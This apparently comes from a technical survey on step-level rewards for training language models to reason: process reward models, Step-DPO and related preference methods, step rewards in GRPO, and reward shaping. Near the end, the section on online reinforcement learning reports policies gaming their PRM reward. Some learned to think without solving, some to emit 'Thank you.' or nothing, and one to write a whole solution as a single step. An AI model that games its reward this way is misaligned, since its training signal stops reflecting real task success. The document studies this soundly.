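Sometimes a program can check a step the way it checks an answer. A calculator is enough to reject "5 × 4 = 19". In formal logic, each line of a proof can include the rule that justifies it. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a small example, a proof that A → (B → A) is always true. The proof assumes A, then assumes B, repeats A, and concludes B → A by the rule for introducing an implication. For each line, a program only needs to confirm that the rule exists and that the earlier lines have the form it requires.

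*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to models that solve tasks by composing predefined operations. Each operation declares its input types and output type, and the training system derives a check from these. The paper describes its step signal as "checked rather than predicted", in contrast to a PRM, which is a learned model and can be wrong or exploited like any other reward model. The method needs no step labels, and the check takes almost no compute.

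A program can catch only the kinds of error it is built to check. If a rollout for the pencil problem says "5 × 3 = 15", the calculator will mark it correct, even though each box holds four pencils. Catching that error requires a formal version of the problem, which a person or model must write correctly. Outside mathematics and code, few steps have such a version. In agent tasks there is often no clear fact about whether a single action was correct, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that PRMs for agents usually estimate this from the task's final outcome. Programs and judges can also be combined, and the same paper cites recent work that uses formal verification tools to produce the labels for training a PRM.

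### Three meanings of a step score

These sources produce numbers that look alike, but a high score can mean three different things:

- **The step is correct.** This is what human labelers, judges and programmatic checks try to establish. It depends on the step and what came before it, and in principle not on which model will continue.
- **Success is likely from here.** Rollout labels estimate this. It depends on the model that finishes the solution, so the same step can have a success rate of 90% with one completer and 10% with another.
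- **The step made success more likely.** This is the change in the chance of success from just before the step to just after it, or the advantage of the step. The implicit reward of a step is of this type, since it is the difference between two running totals.

An invented rollout for the pencil problem shows how far they can diverge. In it, the policy has an 80% chance of success before it writes anything.

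| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are five boxes of four, and three more." | yes | 80% | 0 |
| "5 × 4 = 20" | yes | 95% | +15 points |
| "20 + 3 = 24" | no | 10% | −85 points |
| "Check: 20 + 3 is 23, not 24." | yes | 99% | +89 points |

The opening line is correct and leaves the policy in a good position, but it contributes nothing. Scoring steps by correctness or by the chance of success would reward this line, but scoring them by progress would not. Progress scores add up to the total change in the chance of success, here 19 points, so extra lines that leave this chance unchanged do not raise the total. However, the correction in the last line earns a large progress score only because of the mistake before it.

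How to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution also depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, it makes sense to multiply them or take the lowest. If each score is the probability of eventual success, multiplying counts the same doubts at every step, and the last score already takes the whole solution into account. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score selected better solutions than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

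*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a process reward should measure progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance that a separate model, the prover, will solve the problem. The choice of prover matters because steps will show no progress if the prover can solve the problem from almost any position or always fails. According to the paper, even a prover weaker than the policy can substantially improve it. Searching for and selecting answers with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than with an outcome reward model.

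## Preference optimisation on single steps

A step score can serve as the reward in online reinforcement learning, or it can determine which of two steps is labelled as chosen in a preference pair. Preference pairs are less demanding, because the score only has to rank the two steps correctly. DPO can then train the policy on these pairs with its usual loss, without running a reward model during training.

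### What DPO does to a rejected solution

For mathematics, the simplest preference pair consists of one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. Because log-probabilities add up, the gradient of the DPO loss splits into one term per step. Let $m$ be the margin $\beta[\ell(y_c) - \ell(y_r)]$, and let $s^c_i$ and $s^r_i$ be step $i$ of the chosen and the rejected solution. The gradient is then

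$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s^c_i \mid x, s^c_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s^r_i \mid x, s^r_{<i})\Big]$$

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which pushes up the probability of every step in the chosen solution and pushes down that of every step in the rejected one, all with the same coefficient, $\beta\sigma(-m)$. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) start from this formula and object that it treats sound and faulty steps alike.

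Suppose the chosen solution to the pencil problem does the whole calculation in one line, "3 + 5 × 4 = 23". The rejected one reads "5 × 4 = 20", "20 + 3 = 24", and "Answer: 24". DPO pushes down the log-probabilities of "5 × 4 = 20" and "20 + 3 = 24" with the same coefficient, although only the addition is wrong.

Much of a rejected solution can be sound, as Liu and colleagues found in failed rollouts. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) marked the first error by hand in 100 long trajectories with wrong answers and found that its position varied widely. A fixed rule, such as rejecting only the second half of each solution, would therefore often start rejecting steps too early or too late.

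Over many pairs, these unfair pushes partly average out, as they do in GRPO, because "5 × 4 = 20" also appears in chosen solutions. But a stored dataset may have only one or two pairs for a given problem.

### Why a shared opening drops out of the loss

Now let both solutions begin with the same text $p$, and call the two continuations $a$ (chosen) and $b$ (rejected). By the chain rule of probability,

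$$\log \pi_\theta(p, a \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(p \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, p)$$

The same holds for the reference model, so the log-ratio splits in the same way: $\ell(p,a) = \ell(p) + \ell(a \mid p)$. The DPO margin depends on the difference between the two log-ratios:

$$\ell(p,a) - \ell(p,b) = \big[\ell(p) + \ell(a \mid p)\big] - \big[\ell(p) + \ell(b \mid p)\big] = \ell(a \mid p) - \ell(b \mid p)$$

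The prefix term $\ell(p)$ no longer appears in the margin. If $\ell(a \mid p)$ is +0.5, $\ell(b \mid p)$ is −0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the margin is 0.48, however much the probability of the prefix has changed. The gradient has no prefix term either, so the loss provides no signal to raise or lower that probability.

The cancellation works token by token. If the two next steps are "20 + 3 = 23" and "20 + 3 = 24", the tokens "20 + 3 =" cancel as well, and the loss depends only on the text from 23 and 24 onward. The text must be identical, so a paraphrase of the same opening would not cancel. Because all predictions share the same weights, an update aimed at the later text can still change the probability of the prefix.

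When two continuations branch from the same partial solution, the preference loss covers everything after the branch point. If both continue to the final answer, the loss also lowers the probability of correct steps that follow the mistake in the rejected continuation. Each continuation must therefore end after one step for the loss to apply only to that step.

### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, did exactly this. For a problem $x$ and correct opening steps $s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}$, they paired a correct next step $s_c$ with an incorrect one $s_r$ and minimised

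$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_c \mid x, s_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_c \mid x, s_{1:k-1})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_r \mid x, s_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_r \mid x, s_{1:k-1})}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with the problem and the correct opening as the prompt. The new work lies in building the pairs:

1. The initial model solves problems with known answers, under a prompt that makes it number its steps. Solutions with a wrong final answer go forward.
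2. GPT-4 or a person checks each of these solutions from the top and stops at the first wrong step. That step becomes the rejected one.
3. The initial model restarts several times from the steps before the error. Continuations that reach the right answer go forward, and the first step of one of them becomes the chosen step.
4. GPT-4 or a person removes pairs whose chosen step is itself wrong, since a continuation can reach the right answer by luck.

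If a rollout reads "5 × 4 = 20", "20 + 3 = 24", the addition is the rejected step. The model restarts after "5 × 4 = 20", and if it continues with "20 + 3 = 23", that becomes the chosen step. The person or GPT-4 only has to find the error, because the model writes the correction.

Lai's team wanted the corrections to come from the model itself because text from another writer usually has a low probability under the initial model. They argue that this probability is then hard to raise in training because the gradient decays. They tested this on one seven-billion-parameter model with an initial accuracy of 54.8% on MATH. Training on corrections written by GPT-4 raised accuracy to 55.1%, and training on the model's own corrections raised it to 55.8%. With 5,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so this result alone is weak evidence.

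The finished dataset had about 10,000 pairs. The larger models went through it four times in batches of 128, which comes to roughly 310 updates. Accuracy before and after was:

| Model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT (7B) | 52.9% | 54.1% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8% | 55.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen1.5-32B-SFT | 54.9% | 56.9% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
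| Llama-3-70B-SFT | 56.9% | 59.5% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7% | 64.7% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4% | 70.8% | 92.4% | 94.0% |

The gains on MATH are modest but never negative, and among the SFT models they grow with model size. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more unused ability for the method to bring out. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, Qwen2-72B-SFT went from solving one problem to solving three, but Qwen2-72B-Instruct dropped from five to four.

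A smaller experiment compared Step-DPO with ordinary DPO, using 5,000 training examples for each. The seven-billion-parameter model reached 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen2-72B-SFT reached 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. The margin on held-out pairs stayed small under ordinary DPO and stopped growing early in training.

These results are from June 2024, and the accuracies are now out of date. Xiong and colleagues have since trained a seven-billion-parameter model to 94.1% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. The difference in accuracy between pairing steps and pairing whole solutions is still of interest, and its size depends on how good the whole-solution method is.

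### A stronger baseline that pairs by final answer

Better methods than ordinary DPO existed in 2024 for learning from whole solutions. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) got large gains without step labels. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every GSM8K training problem. The team then sampled at most ten pairs per problem, each containing one solution with a correct final answer and one with an incorrect final answer. After training on these pairs, the new model wrote the next round's solutions and served as that round's reference model.

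They added one term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The extra term is the average negative log-likelihood per token of the chosen solution, with its weight $\alpha$ set to 1. This term directly counters preference displacement, in which the chosen solution becomes less likely during DPO.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K accuracy |
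|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Round 1 pairs, DPO only | 61.8% |
| Round 1 chosen solutions, SFT only | 65.2% |
| Round 1 pairs, DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

On the same pairs, adding the likelihood term raised accuracy by 11.3 points. Pang's team also tracked log-probabilities during training. The chosen solutions became less likely with DPO alone and more likely with the extra term, while the gap between chosen and rejected solutions grew in both cases. SFT on the chosen solutions raised the probability of the rejected ones almost as much as that of the chosen ones. In this experiment, preference displacement coincided with a large loss of accuracy. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a matching theoretical result, that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than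 it raises that of chosen ones.

The best weight for the term varies. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 on a general chat benchmark and got the best result at 0.03. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), published in October, still trains with the loss and finds that it outperforms plain DPO in that setting too.

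Lai and colleagues compared Step-DPO only with DPO that had neither the likelihood term nor fresh pairs. Some of the advantage they found might disappear against Pang's method, which uses both. A step-level method needs to beat that stronger baseline to justify collecting step labels.

### Planted errors, weighted steps and unpaired labels

Step-DPO needs someone to find the first error in a solution. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) avoided this by starting from a correct solution and having the model generate an incorrect version. They cut the solution at a random step and let the model continue from there at a raised sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The temperature began at 1.1 and rose by 0.05 with each new step, up to 1.4, because a high temperature from the start produced garbled text. They kept continuations that reached a wrong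 final answer. The original solution is then the chosen output and the incorrect one is the rejected output, with both sharing everything before the cut.

The loss covers all the steps after the cut, so the error may be in any of them, with correct steps before or after it. The team also mixed in ordinary pairs of whole solutions to train the general form of a solution. They report consistent gains over plain DPO on three 7-billion-parameter models, and a 20-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 88.5% on GSM8K and 58.1% on MATH in July 2024.

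The method assumes that a solution with the right answer has correct steps throughout. Lu's team read 87 such solutions and found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. The ProcessBench annotations showed that the assumption is much weaker on harder problems. Mistakes made at a high temperature also may not be the ones the policy makes in normal use. Step-DPO avoids this problem because it collects the model's ordinary failures.

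Xu's Full-Step-DPO keeps whole solutions and changes the gradient instead. A PRM gives each step a score $r_i$, and a weight $w_i$ multiplies that step's term in the gradient:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \;\;\text{(chosen)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \;\;\text{(rejected)}$$

Training pushes hardest to raise the probability of high-scoring steps in a chosen solution and to lower that of low-scoring steps in a rejected one. Suppose a PRM gives the three lines of the rejected pencil solution 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 5. The weights are then 0.01, 0.37 and 0.62, so the correct multiplication is barely penalised. With $\gamma$ at 1, the weights are 0.19, 0.38 and 0.42, and the multiplication receives about a fifth of the penalty. With $\gamma$ at 0, all steps count equally, and the method is the same as ordinary DPO apart from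 a factor of one over the number of steps.

The method therefore depends on its PRM. To train it, Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step according to whether its solution reached the correct final answer. This requires neither GPT-4 nor extra rollouts, but it labels "5 × 4 = 20" as wrong whenever the addition after it is wrong. The PRM can learn that such a step is correct only from similar steps in successful solutions. As the previous section described, a PRM trained on such pseudo-labels was very poor at locating errors. Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that their method outperformed both DPO and Step-DPO on four base models. A PRM that cannot find the exact error may still be good enough to shift some weight away from sound steps.

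Both methods still need pairs. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, did without them by building on Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that trains on single outputs with a label of good or bad. For a step with log-ratio $\ell(s)$, the loss is

$$\lambda_{+}\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell(s) - z))\big] \;\;\text{if good}, \qquad \lambda_{-}\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - \ell(s)))\big] \;\;\text{if bad}$$

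The baseline $z$ is a KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and the two $\lambda$ weights allow good and bad steps to count differently. The loss falls as good steps become more likely relative to the baseline and bad steps become less likely. A second loss of the same form covers the whole solution, which is labelled by its final answer. Step-KTO minimises the sum of the two losses.

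The unpaired form has the practical advantage that it can use a step even if no alternative to it exists. It also weights examples differently. DPO gives most weight to badly misordered pairs, while the KTO loss is steepest near the baseline and flattens in both directions, so a good step that the policy has made very unlikely gets only a small gradient.

Lin's team took its step labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted with the reference solution. Rahman and colleagues found that judges who see the answer are biased, so these labels may partly repeat the outcome signal. Step-KTO reached 63.2% on MATH-500, compared with 53.4%. Its baselines included Pang's iterative method, trained on the same number of examples.

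Later evidence on step labels for KTO is weaker. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) labels individual functions in a program as well as the whole program. In two comparisons of seven scores each, KTO with function labels mostly matched or slightly beat outcome-only KTO, never by more than 1.5 points.

The methods so far differ in where the rejected text comes from, what the loss covers and who supplies the labels:

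| Method | Rejected text | What the loss covers | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative RPO (Pang) | Whole wrong solutions | All steps equally, plus likelihood of the chosen solution | Answer key |
| Step-DPO | The model's own first error | One step on each side | Answer key, and GPT-4 or a person |
| Step-Controlled DPO | Errors planted after a random step | All steps after the cut | Answer key |
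| Full-Step-DPO | Whole wrong solutions | All steps, weighted by score | PRM trained on final answers |
| Step-KTO | Any step or solution labelled bad | Each step, and the whole solution | Prompted judge and answer key |

### Pairs from tree search

A search tree produces step pairs as a by-product. Each node is a partial solution, and its children are different next steps, so any two children of one node share the same prefix. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) repeatedly picks a promising node, adds children, evaluates them and passes the values back up the tree. After enough rounds, each step has an estimated Q value. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes MCTS-DPO, which uses a step with a high Q value as the chosen one and a step with a low Q value as the rejected one. The Q values are derived from the model's evaluation of its own steps.

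Two papers from 2024 tried to use more of the tree. *TPO* (2024) ranks whole lists of branches instead of extracting pairs, and adjusts each step's reward according to how closely that step is related to the one it competes with. *CPL* (2024) adds the estimated advantages of the two steps to the DPO loss, because some pairs differ far more in value than others. It also argues that searching for a first error explores too little of the solution space, although it grants that such a search may give more accurate pairs.

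The most informative recent experiment is *PRO-Step*, from September 2026, which trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search engine. Its generative PRM rates each new step as sound or flawed, so the tree search can evaluate a branch without finishing it. A finished branch gets a score for how well its answer matches the correct one. Both the ratings and these scores shrink with depth to discourage long searches. The method ranks sibling steps by adding the PRM's rating of each step to the average value of the branches below it. Two siblings become a preference pair if their totals differ by more than a set threshold.

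Suppose the *Jaws* agent has found that Steven Spielberg directed the film. One branch then searches for his date of birth and another for the film's release date. The PRM can reject the release-date search immediately, even if that branch later reaches Truman by chance. The loss excludes the retrieved documents because they come from the search engine, not the policy.

From 5,000 questions the team built 15,877 pairs, and used the resulting step data to compare three training methods. The scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference:

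| Test set | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 38.8 | 41.8 | 40.5 |
| HotpotQA | 36.7 | 32.3 | 38.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.9 | 36.1 | 44.1 |
| Bamboogle | 31.2 | 20.8 | 36.8 |
| MuSiQue | 11.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Average | 30.2 | 28.0 | 34.5 |

SFT trained only on the chosen steps, so its deficit suggests that the rejected steps carry useful information. KTO did even worse on average, and *PRO-Step* concludes that a direct contrast between two steps is essential. The evidence for that is less clear than the averages suggest. KTO and DPO differed in their labels as well as their loss, because KTO's labels were based only on the PRM's assessment of each step, whereas the ranking behind the DPO pairs also included how the branches turned out. Bamboogle also has only 125 questions but counts for a fifth of the average. Without it, SFT and KTO both average about 30 and DPO averages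 34.

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* trained models with DPO and outcome-only KTO on the same pool of candidate programs, and KTO did slightly better than DPO on five of seven scores.

*PRO-Step* also measures the PRM's contribution by running the search with only final answers to value steps. The average was then 32.7, so the PRM's verdicts added 1.8 points. Search-R1, an agent trained by online reinforcement learning on final answers, scored 32.0 after training on about 170,000 examples. PRO-Step used fewer questions, but it also ran a tree search on each one and had a 32-billion-parameter model annotate 31,728 trajectories for the PRM, so it did not necessarily use less compute.

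The team tried to enlarge the dataset by adding steps regenerated with the PRM's feedback to the pairs, but the average fell by 10.7 points. The regenerated steps had drifted away from how the policy searches and reasons on its own. This result supports Lai's preference for self-generated corrections much more strongly than the 0.7-point difference Lai reported.

### Refreshing the pairs

Stored pairs match the policy best when the policy, or a copy of it, has just written them. Pang tested the value of new pairs by doubling the number of pairs in the first round. That raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round with new pairs reached 78.0%. More old pairs were clearly no substitute for the second round, although that round also started from a new reference model.

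Xiong and colleagues applied the same idea to steps in November 2026. They trained for four rounds of about 3,000 problems each. In every round, the current policy wrote solutions, and the team picked four steps in each solution and sampled alternative versions of those steps. They estimated each version's chance of leading to the right answer from eight rollouts, mostly generated by a small, fast model. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo helps by carrying forward several partial solutions at once and reweighting them with a learned estimate of their prospects.

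The score of a step is the change in the log of this chance, and a pair is used only if the two logs differ by more than 0.4, so the chosen step must make success at least about 1.5 times as likely as the rejected one does. The log scale makes this rule strict for easy positions and lenient for hard ones. If the estimates were plain fractions of eight rollouts, eight successes against six would not qualify, but three against two would. One success against none would give a very large gap, so a single lucky rollout could decide a pair on a hard problem.

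The averages over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and logic were:

| Base model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 47.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 53.4% | 60.3% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 59.1% | 60.0% |

Step-DPO beat DPO by six to eight points, a much larger gap than in Lai's experiment. The DPO baseline also had four rounds of fresh pairs, so the gap reflects the use of steps rather than the fresh data. GRPO learned only from final answers and did about as well as Step-DPO. It may have been at a disadvantage, since it sampled only four attempts per problem and had a limit of 4,096 tokens, half of Step-DPO's.

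Xiong's full system adds a small planner that writes a short description of each step before the main model carries it out. The system averaged 66.1% on the Llama model with step pairs for both parts, compared with 55.3% with whole-solution pairs.

### Stale pairs, step boundaries and dead ends

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the age of the data the main limitation of standard DPO. As training proceeds, the policy's output resembles the stored pairs less and less, and the loss keeps correcting text that no longer matters. Step pairs can go stale when the policy stops making the mistake in the pair or stops writing the opening that led up to it.

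Fresh pairs solve this. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that iterative DPO consistently beats DPO on fixed data, but has to generate and annotate responses again in every round. For step pairs, the annotation includes a judge or a set of rollouts for each candidate step. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), errors can also grow over several rounds, because a policy that has learned from noisy preferences usually becomes the next round's reference model and passes its bias into the new objective.

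The text must also divide into steps. Lai's team made the model number them, and Lin's team used a special marker. Xiong's team had a large model divide long reasoning traces after they were generated. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains Step-DPO on labels from a Math-Shepherd PRM, uses only solutions written in an explicit step-by-step style because their step boundaries are clearest. Agent tasks are easier to divide because each action ends where the environment responds. *EvoCUA* (2026) builds pairs for computer-use agents at the action where a failed run went wrong.

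Even when step boundaries are clear, the first wrong step may be the wrong target for a model that checks its work, because the model can make an error in a long reasoning trace and later correct it. Step-DPO's data construction stops at the first error, so it provides no examples of recovery. *PRO-Step* also labels the steps after an error, because a search agent can recover from a bad query by issuing a better one.

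Finally, a preference shows only that one step is better than another, not that it is good. If the chosen step leads to success in two rollouts out of eight and the rejected step in one, the pair may be labelled correctly even though the chosen step usually fails. A step can also be true without helping to solve the problem. Lai's procedure guards against the worst cases, since every chosen step comes from a continuation that reached the right answer, but a single success doesn't show that the step is generally a good choice.

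*GPO* (2025) describes what step pairs can teach in the ideal case. It proves that if the advantage of each step determines the preferences, DPO on shared-prefix pairs has the same solution as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by $e^{A/\beta}$. The resulting policy is

$$\pi^*(s \mid x, p) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x, p)\; e^{A(s)/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the best policy in RLHF, with the advantage in place of the reward. The match is exact only if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that a slightly better step wins slightly more often than it loses. Labels that always favour the better step show which one is better but not by how much. The advantage is also defined with the reference model finishing the solution. A step that is best for the reference model may not be best for the trained policy, which may be able to complete a harder but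 more reliable route.

For this reason, several of the methods also use the final answer in training. Lu's team mixes in pairs of whole solutions, Step-KTO adds a separate loss for the outcome, and PRO-Step uses the results of finished branches to help choose the preferred step.

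## Step rewards in online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning places stricter demands on step scores than DPO on step pairs does, because the update uses the scores directly, so their size matters as well as their rank. Training also shifts the policy towards text that the scorer overrates. PRMs are often better than ORMs at choosing among finished solutions, but according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, they are less clearly better in online training. Part of the difficulty comes from how step scores are converted into advantages.

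### Process-supervised GRPO

Besides ordinary GRPO, in which all tokens of a rollout share one advantage, *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for step scores:

1. The policy writes a group of rollouts for one problem.
2. A PRM scores every step, and the algorithm attaches each score to the last token of its step.
3. The algorithm normalises the scores by subtracting the mean of all step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation.
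4. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps in the rollout.

If $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in rollout $i$, and $R$ is the set of all step scores in the group, the advantage of every token in step $k$ is

$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{j \ge k} \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Only later scores count towards a step, because a step can influence only what the policy writes next. The policy update then works as in ordinary GRPO.

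Here is an invented group of two rollouts for the pencil problem:

| Step | PRM score | Normalised score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rollout: "5 × 4 = 20" | 0.9 | +0.70 | +2.11 |
| "20 + 3 = 23" | 0.9 | +0.70 | +1.41 |
| "Answer: 23" | 0.9 | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| Second rollout: "5 × 4 = 20" | 0.9 | +0.70 | −2.11 |
| "20 + 3 = 24" | 0.2 | −1.27 | −2.82 |
| "Answer: 24" | 0.1 | −1.55 | −1.55 |

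The correct multiplication gets +2.11 in one rollout and −2.11 in the other, so the two values cancel. The wrong addition gets the largest penalty. Ordinary GRPO would have given −1 to every token in the second rollout.

In *DeepSeekMath*'s tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the version with step rewards did slightly better than the one with outcome rewards. *Rewarding Progress* reports that earlier automatically labelled PRMs improved on ORMs by only 1–2%.

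A fixed PRM also becomes less suitable as the policy's outputs move away from the solutions the PRM was trained on. *DeepSeekMath* therefore retrained the reward model on the policy's new outputs, mixed with 10% of the older data. Two rounds of retraining improved results, with most of the gain coming in the first.

### Why summing scores pays for length

If the training reward is the sum of the raw step scores, a solution with five steps at 0.9 gets 4.5 and one with twelve steps at 0.5 gets 6.0. The second solution gets the higher reward, although a PRM score of 0.5 means that each of its steps is as likely to be wrong as right. If the scores are independent probabilities of correctness, the chance that every step is correct is 59% for the first solution and about 0.02% for the second.

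Subtracting the group mean, as process-supervised GRPO does, fixes this particular case. If these two rollouts make up the group, the mean is 0.62, so each step at 0.5 now counts against its rollout. The problem returns as soon as both solutions score above the mean. Add a poor rollout and make the long one somewhat better:

| Rollout | Raw sum | Advantage of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | +5.5 |
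| 12 steps at 0.8 | 9.6 | +7.4 |
| 10 steps at 0.4 | 4.0 | −12.8 |

The opening of the twelve-step solution is reinforced more strongly, although all its steps score lower than those of the five-step solution. Any step that scores above the group mean adds to the advantage of everything before it. Steps below the mean reduce that advantage, so a policy that is likely to make mistakes can raise its total by stopping early.

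Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, give a real example. A model had to rotate a complex number about a point. It wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then six steps of solution, some of them wrong. The PRM's scores could be negative, and it sensibly gave negative scores to the wrong steps. But summing the scores from each step onwards gave these values, before subtracting any baseline:

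| Step | PRM score | Sum from here on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | +2.54 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | +1.57 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | +0.82 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The update makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including step 4, which the PRM scored at 0.90. Repeated over many problems, this teaches the policy to think about a problem without solving it. The cause is the summing of rewards, not an error in the PRM's scores.

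### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often take a solution's lowest step score as its overall score. Cheng and colleagues brought this rule into training. Let step $w$ be the one with the lowest score. The return, which is the total reward that a step is credited with, becomes

$$G_k = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } k \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } k > w \end{cases}$$

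The five steps at 0.9 now earn 0.9, the twelve at 0.5 earn 0.5, and extra steps can no longer raise the total. In practice the method uses a smooth version. It multiplies each score by a weight and then sums the results as usual:

$$r^*_k = \frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_k$$

The lowest scores get the largest weights, and as $T$ approaches zero, the sum of the weighted scores approaches the lowest score. Suppose a PRM gives the three lines of the wrong pencil solution scores of 0.9, −0.6 and −0.4. With $T$ at 0.1, the value used in training, the weighted scores are about 0, −0.53 and −0.05. The returns for the three lines are then −0.58, −0.58 and −0.05.

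In this example, the rule penalises the correct multiplication as much as the wrong addition, because both come no later than the worst step. Steps after the worst one get almost no credit, even if they correct the mistake. The minimum is also sensitive to errors by the PRM. If the PRM wrongly gives a very low score to 5% of sound steps, independently of each other, then 64% of flawless twenty-step solutions contain at least one such score.

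Still, the minimum made training much more stable. Cheng's team trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, well below the 39.5% that the model had started from. This happened even when some problems also carried a verifiable reward. With the minimum, the results were:

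| Training reward | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Verifiable reward only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| PRM only, minimum | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| PRM with answers for a tenth of the problems, minimum | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Nearly all of the last row's large lead over the others comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, and the scores are from each run's best checkpoint. Speed is a clearer benefit, since the runs with a PRM reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps.

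Using the minimum also encourages shorter responses, because another step can lower the score but never raise it. In all the team's runs with only a PRM as reward, the policy eventually learned to output an irrelevant line such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. In one run this began at training step 270, when the process reward rose and the number of correct answers fell sharply. A conventional PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so it cannot take into account that no solution follows. Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented this behaviour.

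The choice of baseline can cause a similar failure. When the team subtracted the group's average step score once for every step, solutions with more steps had more subtracted in total. The policy learned to write its whole solution as a single very long step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to score.

### Potential-based shaping

Instead of replacing the goal with a better summary of the step scores, a designer can keep the outcome reward and ask which step rewards are safe to add to it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, answered this for reinforcement learning in general. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Whenever the policy moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the reward

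$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, but language-model training usually sets it to 1. Over a rollout with states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the added rewards then sum to

$$\big[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_{n-1})\big] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. With a discount, the same cancellation leaves $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential of every finished rollout is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the prompt, not on the policy. The expected total reward of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

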